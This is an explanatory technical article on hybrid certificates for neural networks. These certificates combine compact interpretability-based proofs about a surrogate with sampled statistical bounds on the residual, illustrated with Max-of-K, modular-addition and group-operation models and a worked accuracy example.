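# Hybrid certificates for neural networks: proving the understood part and bounding the rest by sampling

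## What is a hybrid certificate, and where does the idea come from?

A hybrid certificate is a guarantee about a trained neural network's performance that combines a mathematical proof with a statistical estimate. Researchers first reverse-engineer part of what the network computes and prove a bound for that part. They then measure the unexplained remainder on random samples and use a standard statistical theorem to bound how much it can reduce the network's performance. For example, the result might be that the model answers at least 93% of inputs correctly, with at most a 1% chance that an unlucky draw of samples has made this statement false.

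The idea grew out of work on compact proofs, which are proofs about a particular network that take far less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs for small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found that unexplained errors that are tiny in practice can add up, in the worst case, until the bound is worthless. Hybrid certificates are one proposed way to avoid this problem.

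### Performance as a number, and an explanation of a model

A proof needs an exact claim. Take a model M, which is a function from inputs to outputs with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An input distribution D gives the probability of each input t together with its correct answer, or label, l. A score f compares the model's output with the label; if the score is accuracy, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected performance is the average score over the distribution:

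s̄ = E[f(l, M(t))], with (l, t) drawn from D.

A performance guarantee is then a number b together with a proof that s̄ ≥ b. Any formally defined score can be used. Gross and colleagues used accuracy, with every input equally likely.

The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it runs. The standard example is a model that finds the largest of several numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to take four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, a task they call Max-of-K. Transformers contain attention heads, which assign a weight to each position in the input and pass on a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. Each of these models had one head. The weight it gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the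 number goes up by one, so 50 gets about forty times the weight of 47. The model finds the maximum because the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies what it attends to into the output.

That account is very nearly right, but not exact. In the matrix that sets the attention weights, one simple pattern, which gives larger numbers more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest component, though the other components are not zero. The simplified computation that the account describes is called the structured part of the model, or the surrogate. The residual is the exact difference between the real computation and the surrogate.

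### The compact-proof template

To turn an explanation into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues split the proof into two pieces. One is a computation, C, which takes a set of weights and returns a number. The other is an argument, Q, which establishes that this number is a valid lower bound whatever the weights happen to be:

for every model M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))].

Running C on the model's weights gives the bound b = C(M). The record of that run, together with Q, is the whole proof. In practice, C is an ordinary program and Q is a pen-and-paper argument, as Gross says in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP. A proof assistant, software that checks each logical step, could handle both.

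Because Q covers all possible weights, the proof doesn't assume that the explanation of the model is correct. Researchers use the explanation only to choose a C that is likely to return a high number with little compute. If they have misread the network, C returns a low number, but that number is still a true bound. This is useful because explanations of neural networks are often somewhat wrong.

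In this scheme, the length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to run C. Gross and colleagues count the arithmetic operations C performs, or how their number grows with the size of the model and the input. They leave out Q because its few pages are negligible compared with the weights of any sizeable model. They also leave out the time it takes to find the proof, so a proof that a team found after studying a network for a year still counts as compact if someone else can check it quickly.

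The brute-force proof and the trivial proof are the two ends of the scale. In the brute-force proof, C runs the model on every input and averages the scores. The bound equals the true performance, but the proof takes the maximum amount of computation. There are 64⁴ possible lists of four numbers, about 17 million, and Gross put the running time at a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64, so lists of twenty would need about 10³⁶ runs. In the trivial proof, C ignores the weights and returns zero. This takes no computation, but the bound is vacuous because every model's accuracy is at least 0%.

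Anyone can reach the points on the straight line between these extremes without understanding the model. For example, running a perfect model on half of the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves at least 50% accuracy with half the computation. The hypothesis behind compact proofs is that an explanation of the model should make it possible to prove a higher bound with the same amount of computation.

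One of the Max-of-K proofs shows how that happens. Attention produces weighted averages, and if every term in an average favours the right answer, the average does too. Gross and colleagues use a version of this fact as their Q. It implies that the model is right on a given list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. C then has to check only the simpler lists. The number of these grows as 64 cubed times the length of the list, whereas the number of lists brute force must check is 64 raised to the power of the length. For lists of four, this proof certifies about 95% accuracy on models whose true accuracy averages 99.92%, with roughly a four-millionth of the arithmetic.

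Shorter proofs rely more on the surrogate, and they still have to account for the residual. A worst-case proof does this by pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would hurt performance most. When Filan asked how much of these proofs concerns what the network does and how much concerns error terms, Gross answered that it was essentially all error terms. Bounding the idealised model takes extremely little compute, but bounding the gap between it and the real model takes as much as running the network several times. A hybrid certificate would bound that gap statistically.

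### What a sample can guarantee

The statistical half relies on concentration inequalities, which are theorems that use an average over random samples to bound the true average, with a stated chance of error. They work because independent samples rarely all err in the same direction. A few lucky draws can distort an average of ten, but an average of ten thousand is extremely unlikely to be off by as much, and the theorem bounds that probability.

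Suppose a model answers 97% of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest of these theorems, a sample of this size has less than a 1% chance of overstating the true accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points. We can therefore say with 99% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95.4%.

The remaining 1%, which statisticians write as delta, is the maximum probability of drawing samples that lead to a false bound. Someone who repeated the whole procedure many times, with fresh samples each time, would announce a false bound at most 1% of the time. Delta is not the chance that a particular model is worse than stated, because that model's accuracy is fixed and either meets the bound or doesn't.

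Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the inside of the network, but it requires independent samples from a single distribution, and we must choose what to measure before looking at them. The measured quantity must also stay within a known range, which accuracy always does because each score is 0 or 1. A residual inside a network has no such guaranteed limit, so one very rare input with an enormous residual could make the true average much larger without appearing in the sample.

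The same requirement appears in another field. *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) concerns neural networks that reconstruct unknown quantities in physical equations. The residual is the amount by which the reconstruction fails to satisfy the equation at a given point. After training, the method measures the residual on a separate validation set of randomly chosen points and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average of its square. This requires assuming a ceiling on the residual. In a hybrid certificate, the ceiling could come from a proof, because compact proofs already provide worst-case limits on residuals, though these limits can be too loose to be of much use alone.

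### Where the proposal comes from

At the end of the 2024 paper, Gross and colleagues wrote that future work might deal with compounding errors by relaxing worst-case guarantees to "typical-case heuristic guarantees". When they announced the paper that June, they called more specifically for clever sampling methods that would give probabilistic bounds on the unstructured noise. They also suggested fine-tuning a network until the noise is gone, or drawing on the work on heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded the project. Heuristic arguments estimate a network's behaviour by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

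The fullest statement of the hybrid idea is an exchange in the AXRP interview of March 2025. Filan had in mind the matrix that sets attention in the Max-of-K model, which is a product of four smaller matrices. One wants to know that, after subtracting the simple pattern the explanation accounts for, the remainder stays small when the four are multiplied together. Computing every entry of the product takes a lot of compute on a large model, so Filan suggested computing a random sample of them, say the square root of the total number. For the toy model's 64-by-64 matrix, that would be 64 of the 4,096 entries. If all the sampled entries are small, the rest should mostly be small too, unless the sample was very unlucky.

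Gross called this a great approach and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with. He had started with proofs because he understood them better and because they don't require assumptions about which things are independent. He wanted to see how the number of sampled points, the length of the proved part, and the tightness of the bound trade off in practice. He also offered his own interpretation of heuristic arguments, which he said was not ARC's. In this interpretation, one proves things about the structured parts of the network and uses a probabilistic, sampling-based method for the parts that are hard to prove things about and look random. This is the basic idea of a hybrid certificate, although neither man gave it a name.

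Gross himself pointed out gaps in the outline. The same matrix can appear in several paths through a network, and it is unclear whether the checker should reuse one set of samples for all of the paths or draw a new set for each. The bounds on the separate paths must then be combined into a claim about the model's output. Filan wanted the randomness to come from the checker's choice of entries rather than from treating the weights themselves as random, which seemed to him a bad idea if someone might have chosen them adversarially. Gross thought the scheme might work, and could believe that even the most naive version would, but he had not worked out what bounds it gives.

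ARC has since shifted its focus to outperforming random sampling as a way to understand a network's outputs, according to its 2025 research update, *Competing with sampling*. Gross's version would instead use sampling as a component.

As of December 2026, there is no known published example of a complete hybrid certificate for a trained network. The closest work is *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), which bounds a network's error rate by the error rate of a simpler surrogate plus the rate at which the two disagree. It estimates the disagreement on random samples that need no labels. For a handwritten-digit classifier with a test error of 0.50%, the method bounds the error rate at 3.45% with 99% confidence, using one of its surrogates. A hybrid certificate would add a surrogate's error and a sampled gap in the same way, and here the sum is small enough to be useful.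 But the bound on the surrogate's error is also statistical. In this case it depends on how few bits are needed to describe the surrogate, and nobody has proved anything about the algorithm the surrogate runs.

Other recent work uses proof without sampling. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026; Gross is a corresponding author) explains how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity at many layers as combinations of a few recognisable features. The proof's error terms are all worst-case, and the resulting bound is informative for individual layers of one common type but vacuous for the whole model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove worst-case limits on the gap between single layers of language models such as GPT-2 and the interpretable networks that researchers substitute for them,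 but they do not bound the full model's performance. For vision models, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a small extracted circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous region of inputs.

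## Why do worst-case proofs fail on small unexplained errors?

A worst-case proof has to allow for every combination of errors that it hasn't ruled out, including the one in which they all push the model towards the same wrong answer. This almost never happens in a trained network, because errors of opposite sign mostly cancel. But proving that they cancel usually means computing them, which is the work a compact proof is meant to avoid. The problem is easy to see in the Max-of-4 models of Gross and colleagues, which are small enough that we can compare the error a proof has to assume with the actual error.

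### Three paths through the model

A Max-of-4 model represents each number from 0 to 63 as a vector of 32 values, the model's width. It scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. Because the model has a single attention head and no other layers, three paths, each a product of matrices, determine its behaviour. The attention-score path, or QK (for the query and key matrices), sets how much attention the head gives each number in the input. The copying path, or OV (for output and value), determines what the head adds to the scores when it attends to a number. The direct path carries the last number in the input to the output without going through the head.

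Multiplying out the matrices along a path gives a 64-by-64 table. In the copying table, a number typically raises its own score by about 22 points more than it raises a rival's. Some other answer gets a bigger boost only for numbers below about 7, and lists made up entirely of such numbers are about 0.01% of the total. The entries of the direct table are around 2.5, which is too small to matter much.

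The explanation simplifies only the attention table. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row (a "rank-one" matrix), and its strength is called a singular value. The strongest pattern in the attention table favours larger numbers and has a singular value of about 7,800, while the next has a value of about 13. The strongest pattern hardly depends on the last number in the list. Gross told Filan he thought the network performs slightly better when this pattern replaces the whole table. By the usual standards of interpretability, the rest of the table therefore does nothing.

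### What each shorter proof gives up

Those usual standards rest on ablation. A researcher replaces part of a network with zeros, its average value, or its value on some other input, and checks whether the network still performs well. If it does, that is good evidence that the network doesn't need the part, but it proves nothing about the values the part really takes. Pessimal ablation instead uses the most harmful values that the proof hasn't excluded. If the model still gets the right answer with those, it must also get it with the real values.

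Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for these models, and the strategies also work on lists of up to twenty numbers. The table below gives the main ones for lists of four, with bounds averaged over the 151 models. In the compute formulas, v is the number of possible inputs per position (64), d is the width (32) and k is the length of the list (4).

| Proof | How the cost grows | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy bound |
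|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) · k · d | about 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³k² | about 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | about 2 million | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | about 2 million | 0.349 |
| Low-rank QK | as sub-cubic, but vd² for attention | about 4 million | 0.675 |
| Quadratic QK | as sub-cubic, but vd for attention | about 2 million | 0.316 |

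The cubic proof checks combinations of three numbers, but the sub-cubic proof has time to check only pairs, so it has to consider some related things separately. For the direct path, it finds the most harm that any last number could do and assumes that much harm for every list. Similarly, it requires the smaller numbers all to be below the largest by a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5, and then assumes that copying them does as much damage as copying the worst number in that range. It counts lists with a closer runner-up as failures. In the model that the team examined most closely, this rule alone excludes about 6.9% of all lists.

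Adding separate worst cases can give a bound that is far too loose, and the mean+diff trick recovers some of the loss. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but there is only enough compute to go through two variables at a time. The obvious method is to add the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g. This gives a valid lower bound, but the two minima may use different values of y. For example, suppose y ranges from 0 to 10, f is within 0.1 of y, and g is within 0.1 of −y. The true sum never falls below −0.2, but the separate minima add up to about −10.

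The trick is to average f over x, which leaves a function of y alone, and to add this average to g before taking the minimum. The proof then pays separately for how far f strays from its average:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [mean_x f(x, y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − mean_x f(x, y)]

In the example, the bound is now −0.4 at worst. The trick works when f depends strongly on y and only weakly on x, which we can learn by interpreting the network. For instance, the direct path of the Max-of-4 models barely depends on the last number. With mean+diff, the sub-cubic bound doubles from 0.349 to 0.702 for about the same amount of compute.

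The low-rank and quadratic proofs save no arithmetic on a network this small. Their advantage is that the computation for the attention path grows more slowly with model size, which would matter in a larger model. All the proofs in the table still multiply out the copying path in full, because the team found no way to bound it with less computation. The accuracy bound hardly changes between the sub-cubic and low-rank proofs, then drops by more than half. The proofs share the same account of how the model works, but they differ in how they bound the noise in the attention table, and this difference causes the drop.

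### How four small errors become one large one

The attention table comes from four matrices. One encodes the last number, two are the query and key matrices, and one encodes the number that the head might attend to. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two patterns from each matrix and put them in the structured part. What remains of each matrix looks random, with entries that roughly follow a bell curve. The product of these four remainders is the error. The proof must bound its spread within a row, meaning the largest entry minus the smallest, because attention depends only on how the numbers' scores compare with one another.

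For the team's main example model, the spread is 1.85 at most. In the same units, the strong pattern separates neighbouring numbers by about 7, so the noise shifts attention by roughly a quarter of the step from one number to the next. Multiplying out the matrices is what makes this figure exact, and cheaper methods give looser ones:

| Method | Bound on the spread | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
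|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply down to two matrices, then use the row rule once | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Row rule at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms (a measure of total size) | 2,732 | about 400 |

The row rule is the main tool of the cheap proofs. It bounds the spread of a row a multiplied by a matrix B:

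spread(aB) ≤ Σ_k |a_k| · spread(row k of B)

The right-hand side is quick to compute because the proof needs only one number for each row of B. But the absolute values discard the signs of the terms, so the rule adds them up as if they all had the same sign. The quadratic proof applies this rule three times in a row, feeding each inflated result into the next step. *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), the slides of a talk on this work, illustrates how errors compound by comparing the exact error of about 1.8 with the recursive bound of about 97.

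An error of 5.67 is less than one step, so the low-rank proof can show that the head attends more to the larger of two neighbouring numbers. With an error of 97, the quadratic proof can't rule out that the head attends more to a number 14 below the largest than to the largest itself. Only about 37% of possible lists have every other number either tied with the largest or more than 14 below it. This largely explains why the accuracy bound drops to 0.316.

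Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless noise. The errors are small in practice, but no known short description of the matrices implies that they must be. The team suspects that often no such description exists. Across the 151 models, the same proof tends to give a higher bound when there is less noise, meaning that the attention table is closer to a single pattern. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounts for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

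### Why the worst case is so far from the typical case

Some simple arithmetic shows where the gap comes from. Take n errors x₁, …, xₙ, each no larger than e in absolute value. If we know nothing else about them, the best possible bound on their sum is

|x₁ + … + xₙ| ≤ |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ n·e,

and the sum reaches this limit if every error has size e and the same sign.

Now suppose that the errors are independent and average zero. The expected square of the sum contains n squared terms, each at most e², and many cross terms of the form E[xᵢxⱼ]. Independence makes each cross term equal to E[xᵢ]·E[xⱼ], which is zero. So the expected square is at most n·e², and the typical size of the sum is at most

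√n · e.

With n = 10,000 errors of size e = 0.001, the worst-case sum is n · e = 10, and the typical sum is √n · e = 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sum exceeds five times the typical value is below four in a million.

Each entry in a product of the Max-of-4 matrices is usually a sum of 32 terms, one for each unit of width. If the signs are random, ignoring them can inflate the result by a factor of up to √32, or about 5.7, at each multiplication. The actual inflation, from 1.85 to 97, is a factor of 52 over three multiplications, or about 3.7 each. In a model of width 4,096, the limit would be 64 for each multiplication and about 260,000 for three. The Topos Institute slides list an exponential dependence on the number of layers among the open problems in scaling up compact proofs.

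A proof cannot simply assume the smaller figure. Gross and colleagues tested how random the noise is in their main example model by replacing the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of similar size. Over 100 trials, the largest spread averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, which is very unlikely to be chance. They also found that the errors are larger for larger numbers. They suggest this is because when the largest number in a list is high, the gap between it and the runner-up tends to be wider, so there is less need for training to remove the noise there.

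The real noise is therefore about 40% worse than random noise, while the proof that needs the least compute must allow for noise more than fifty times worse than the real noise. A method that measured the real entries would avoid both underestimating and overestimating the noise, although how much hidden structure residuals contain is a separate question.

Four matrices in a row are a simple model of a network with non-linear functions between its matrices, as nearly all networks have. A proof about such a network has to consider all the ways these functions might interact, which soon amounts to running the network on every input. The four small matrices alone don't pose this difficulty, because a computer can multiply them in an instant. When Filan raised this objection, Gross agreed that the multiplication is practical even in large networks.

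Gross also described what looks like noise for one task but comes from parts of the network that do useful work on another, so researchers can't train it away without damaging the network. Such parts usually interfere very little, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But proving this for a particular set of directions requires comparing them in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of directions.

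### Modular addition: neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave the first compact proofs for a network with a non-linear layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They fixed the attention at a constant value, so most of the computation happens in a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier researchers had worked out what this layer computes, but only by running it on every input.

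The network represents numbers as angles on a circle, and each neuron mostly handles waves of a single frequency k. A neuron also has an input angle φ, which shifts the wave it receives, and an output angle that is almost exactly 2φ. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up the neurons of one frequency approximates an integral with a known answer:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

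Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k includes the factor that converts numbers into angles. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Its input angle gives the rectangle's position, and its weights give the width.

In this proof, the surrogate is the exact integral, and the real layer deviates from it in two ways. The layer uses finitely many unevenly spaced rectangles, which causes an integration error. Its output angles are also not exactly twice the input angles, which causes an angle error.

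The team bounded the integration error using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2. At a distance x from the point where a neuron samples the curve, the rectangle's height can therefore be wrong by at most 2x. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for all a, b and c. The bound on the angle error is a sum of the neurons' individual deviations, each weighted by the width of its rectangle.

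When the team ran every input, the integration error for the main model's four frequencies was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size. The proved bounds, which cover both kinds of error, are between 48% and 70%, about 11 to 16 times the measured error. They are informative because they are below 100%, but they limit the error in the layer's output and don't guarantee the model's accuracy. They also cover only the part of ReLU that bends. The rest is linear, and the proof can handle it exactly.

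Yip and colleagues traced much of the looseness to cancellation. The sum overestimates the area where the rectangles crowd together and underestimates it in a sparser region next to it. These errors partly cancel, but the team found no efficient way to prove by how much. The same loss of signs occurs in the attention table, but here the researchers understand the network's algorithm very well.

The same result appeared in other models. The team trained 151 networks and computed bounds for the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. The real error was below 10% for 82% of the pairs of network and frequency. For those pairs, the median proved bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

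### Group operations: a margin against an error

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compares the surrogate with the residual in a way that directly yields an accuracy bound. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and their task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

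The proof uses the interpretation to build an idealised copy of the network, in which every weight follows the explanation exactly. It then computes two quantities for each input. One is the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of its nearest rival. The other is an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could depart from the idealised ones in a way that closes this gap. Writing f for the real scores, g for the idealised scores, c for the correct answer and z for any rival,

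f(c) − f(z) ≥ [g(c) − g(z)] − [|g(z) − f(z)| + g(c) − f(c)].

If the margin is larger than the possible error, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, and the real network must be correct on that input. The accuracy bound is the fraction of inputs that pass this test. A hybrid certificate could keep the same comparison and replace the worst-case error with a sampled one.

The explanation also makes the proof faster to compute. Wu and colleagues found that their networks approximately respect the symmetries of the task. The idealised network respects them perfectly, so its margin is the same for every input, and one run of that network is enough to compute it. Across 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

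The bounds on accuracy were near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. For 45% of the networks, the bound was at least 95%. The average bound was 50.4%, although brute force showed an average accuracy of 100%. The bounds may split this way partly because the margin is constant, so an error limit slightly above it can make the proof fail for almost every input at once.

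In many of the networks with poor bounds, the explanation was wrong. The team found that a quantity that should have been constant across neurons varied, or that some expected neurons were missing. In the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%. These failures therefore differ from those in the Max-of-4 models, where the explanation was right and the noise was small.

A third case is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues also built a proof from an earlier explanation of the same networks, in which each neuron treats certain blocks of rearrangements alike. It gave a bound of 0% every time because the worst-case errors were larger than the idealised margins, which were above zero. They argue that this explanation leaves out much of what the networks do, but acknowledge that their proof may have assumed more harm than necessary. Measuring the real errors on a sample of inputs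 would help to show whether the explanation was poor or the proof too pessimistic, which the 0% bound can't do.

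## How is a hybrid certificate put together, and what does it state?

We could turn the accuracy proof of Wu and colleagues into a hybrid certificate by replacing its worst-case limit on the error with one taken from random samples. The new limit would hold for most inputs instead of all, and an unlucky draw of samples could make it wrong.

### The construction in six steps

Most of the following steps have precedents, but nobody has published all of them together for a reverse-engineered network. Here, f denotes the scores that the real network gives to the possible answers, and g denotes the surrogate's scores.

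1. Fix the surrogate g, together with the input distribution D, the measure of performance and the confidence level. For a Max-of-4 model, g could be the same network with the strongest attention pattern in place of the full attention table.
2. Prove how well g performs on D. This is an ordinary compact proof, and it should be cheap if g is simple.
3. Define the residual as the exact difference r = f − g, so that f = g + r on every input.
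4. Prove how much a residual of a given size can change the measure of performance.
5. Draw fresh inputs from D, run both f and g on each one, and record the size of the residual. A statistical theorem turns these records into an upper limit with the chosen confidence.
6. Combine this limit with the results of steps 2 and 4 to get a bound on the performance of f.

As with a compact proof, a mistaken explanation can't make the certificate false. Whatever the explanation leaves out ends up in r and lowers the final bound.

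Steps 2 and 5 must use the same distribution. For example, if the proof covers 97% of all possible lists of four numbers, we can't combine it with residuals measured on lists that people typed in.

The samples must also be fresh, meaning they played no part in choosing g or anything else in step 1. Otherwise a researcher could adjust the surrogate until it fitted those inputs, and the measured residuals would be smaller than the typical ones. The same rule applies to ordinary test sets. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) describes a standard theorem by John Langford that bounds a classifier's error rate from its mistakes on a test set, and that can be used only to evaluate a classifier, not to train one. Researchers can use any other data to find the surrogate, because step 2 proves its performance however they found it.

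Step 4 is easiest when the residual is a difference between final scores. If the residual is measured earlier in the network, the proof must cover its effect on every later computation. For example, if the residual is the noise in the attention table of a Max-of-4 model, the proof must show that the head still attends most to the largest number, and also how the altered attention weights affect the scores through the copying path.

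In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) study networks that label every pixel of an image, such as a lung scan. They ask how the network's scores can vary when someone alters the image within set limits. They find a region that must contain all of a surrogate's scores for the altered images, then enlarge it by a limit on f − g estimated from samples. With 8,000 samples, they have 99.7% confidence that the enlarged region contains the real network's scores for at least 99.9% of random alterations.

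Their surrogate runs the full network and then moves the output to the nearest point in a region spanned by earlier outputs. This makes step 2 trivial, since the surrogate's scores can't leave that region, but it explains nothing about how the network works. An earlier version of the method used a small trained network as the surrogate, but in the new experiments the software that computes the surrogate's possible outputs ran out of time or memory when the alterations affected too many pixels. A hybrid certificate needs a surrogate that is simple enough to prove things about and close enough to the real network to leave a small residual.

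### A bound on average loss

A loss is a penalty for a bad output, so a lower loss is better. On any input, the model's loss equals the surrogate's loss plus the difference between the two. Averaging over D gives

E[loss(f)] = E[loss(g)] + E[loss(f) − loss(g)].

Step 2 provides an upper limit on the surrogate's average loss. Step 4 provides a function e(r), which is the most that a residual r can add to the loss. It follows that

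E[loss(f)] ≤ E[loss(g)] + E[e(r)].

The model's expected loss is at most the surrogate's expected loss plus the expected effect of the residual, and only this last term needs sampling.

The function e depends on the kind of loss. *Interactions between crosscoder features* starts with a simplified case where the loss is the distance between the network's final activations and the correct ones. Going directly from one point to another is never longer than going by way of a third, so the model's loss is at most the distance from its activations to the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, plus the distance from the reconstruction to the correct activations. In this case, e(r) is the length of the residual.

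The paper bounds this length by working through the network one layer at a time. If ε_l is the limit on the error after layer l, then

ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + (the new error from layer l),

where K_l is the most that the layer can stretch the difference between any two inputs. If K_l were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start would grow about a thousandfold in the calculation, even if the real layers hardly stretched it at all. Sampling the residual at the final layer would avoid this, because the measurement includes only the error that actually arrives there.

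For language models, the usual measure is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer c. In terms of the scores,

loss(f) = log Σ_z exp(f(z)) − f(c),

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. Let R be the largest amount by which the residual moves any score on a given input. The logarithm of the sum then changes by at most R, and so does f(c), which means that the loss rises by at most 2R. This gives

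E[loss(f)] ≤ E[loss(g)] + 2·E[R].

Bounding the average of R from samples also requires a ceiling on R, which a proved range would supply.

Log-loss also complicates the proof about the surrogate. The shorter Max-of-4 proofs count a list as wrong if its two largest numbers are too close together. This is harmless for accuracy, because a wrong answer lowers the score by at most one point. But log-loss has no maximum, so these proofs would need an explicit limit on the loss for such lists, as Gross and colleagues note.

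### A bound on accuracy

For accuracy, choose a threshold t and suppose that R is no larger than t on some input. The score of the correct answer c can then fall by at most t, and the score of a rival z can rise by at most t. So

f(c) − f(z) ≥ [g(c) − t] − [g(z) + t] = [g(c) − g(z)] − 2t.

If the surrogate's margin is above 2t, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, and the model is correct.

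The model can therefore be wrong only if the surrogate's margin is 2t or less, or if R is above t. We don't know how these two groups of inputs overlap. In the worst case they don't overlap at all, and every input with a large residual is one that would otherwise have passed the test. Subtracting the whole second group covers this case:

accuracy ≥ P(surrogate margin > 2t) − P(R > t).

The first probability comes from the proof and the second from the samples. The argument does not require residuals to be independent of margins, so it holds even if the residual tends to be large on the inputs where the surrogate does well.

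Each sample now shows only whether R is above t, so a residual a million times larger than t counts the same as one slightly above it. Unlike the bound on average loss, the accuracy bound therefore doesn't need a proved range for the residual.

A higher threshold t makes large residuals rarer but requires a larger margin from the surrogate. The best threshold depends on the distributions of the residuals and the margins, and researchers can look for it on separate data before drawing the final samples. In the idealised networks of Wu and colleagues, the margin is the same for every input, so t should be just under half the margin.

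The factor of 2 is sometimes larger than necessary. If the residual adds 5 to every score, R is 5 but the margin doesn't change. The proof by Wu and colleagues instead limits how much the error can reduce the margin, and a sampled version could measure that reduction directly. This would require the correct answer for each sample, whereas R can be computed from two sets of scores without labels.

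The closest published method to this bound is DeepPAC, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. It tests whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer when an image is slightly altered. The tool samples altered versions of the image and fits a linear formula to the differences between the correct label's score and the other labels' scores. It also finds a limit λ such that, with a stated confidence, the gap between the formula and the network exceeds λ on at most a fraction ε of the alterations. It then checks whether the formula gives the right answer by a margin of more than λ on every alteration in the range, including those it never sampled. If so, the network is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the alterations, with the same confidence.

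In terms of the accuracy bound, the surrogate passes the margin test on 100% of inputs, and the residual exceeds its limit on at most a fraction ε of them. Li and colleagues applied DeepPAC to 20 networks, including image classifiers far too large to verify exactly. But DeepPAC's surrogate is a fitted formula that doesn't describe the network's algorithm, and each result covers only inputs near one image.

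DeepPAC also doesn't need fresh samples, because the theorem behind it accounts for the fitting. But it needs more samples as the number of fitted quantities grows. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,600 samples with one fitted quantity and about 200,000 with a thousand. If researchers fix the surrogate in advance, they don't need these extra samples.

### A worked example

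As a hypothetical example, suppose a proof shows that the surrogate's margin exceeds 2t on at least 97% of inputs. Researchers then draw 20,000 fresh inputs and find that R exceeds t on 12 of them.

The observed rate is 12/20,000, or 0.0006, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson limit is an exact upper limit for yes-or-no counts. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) defines it, in effect, as the rate above which a count this low would have a probability of less than delta. With delta at 1%, the limit here is about 0.00114. At that rate, we would expect about 23 large residuals among the 20,000 inputs, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be only 1%.

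The certificate then follows by subtraction:

accuracy ≥ 0.97 − 0.00114 ≈ 0.9689, with 99% confidence.

Nearly all of the gap between this figure and 100% comes from the 3% of inputs that the proof doesn't cover. Even if the researchers had found no large residuals, the bound could not have exceeded 97%. To raise the bound much, they would need a better proof about the surrogate, or a smaller residual that allowed a lower t.

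### Sharing delta among several samples

Some certificates need more than one sampled limit, for example when researchers measure the noise separately in the attention and copying paths, or try several values of t and report the best result. Each limit has its own chance of being false, and the final bound relies on all of them.

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If we give each of K sampled limits a delta of 0.01/K, the chance that any of them is false is therefore at most 1%. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) does this with Clopper-Pearson limits, one for each of K groups of predictions. The shares of the 0.01 need not be equal, so a term that matters more can have a larger one.

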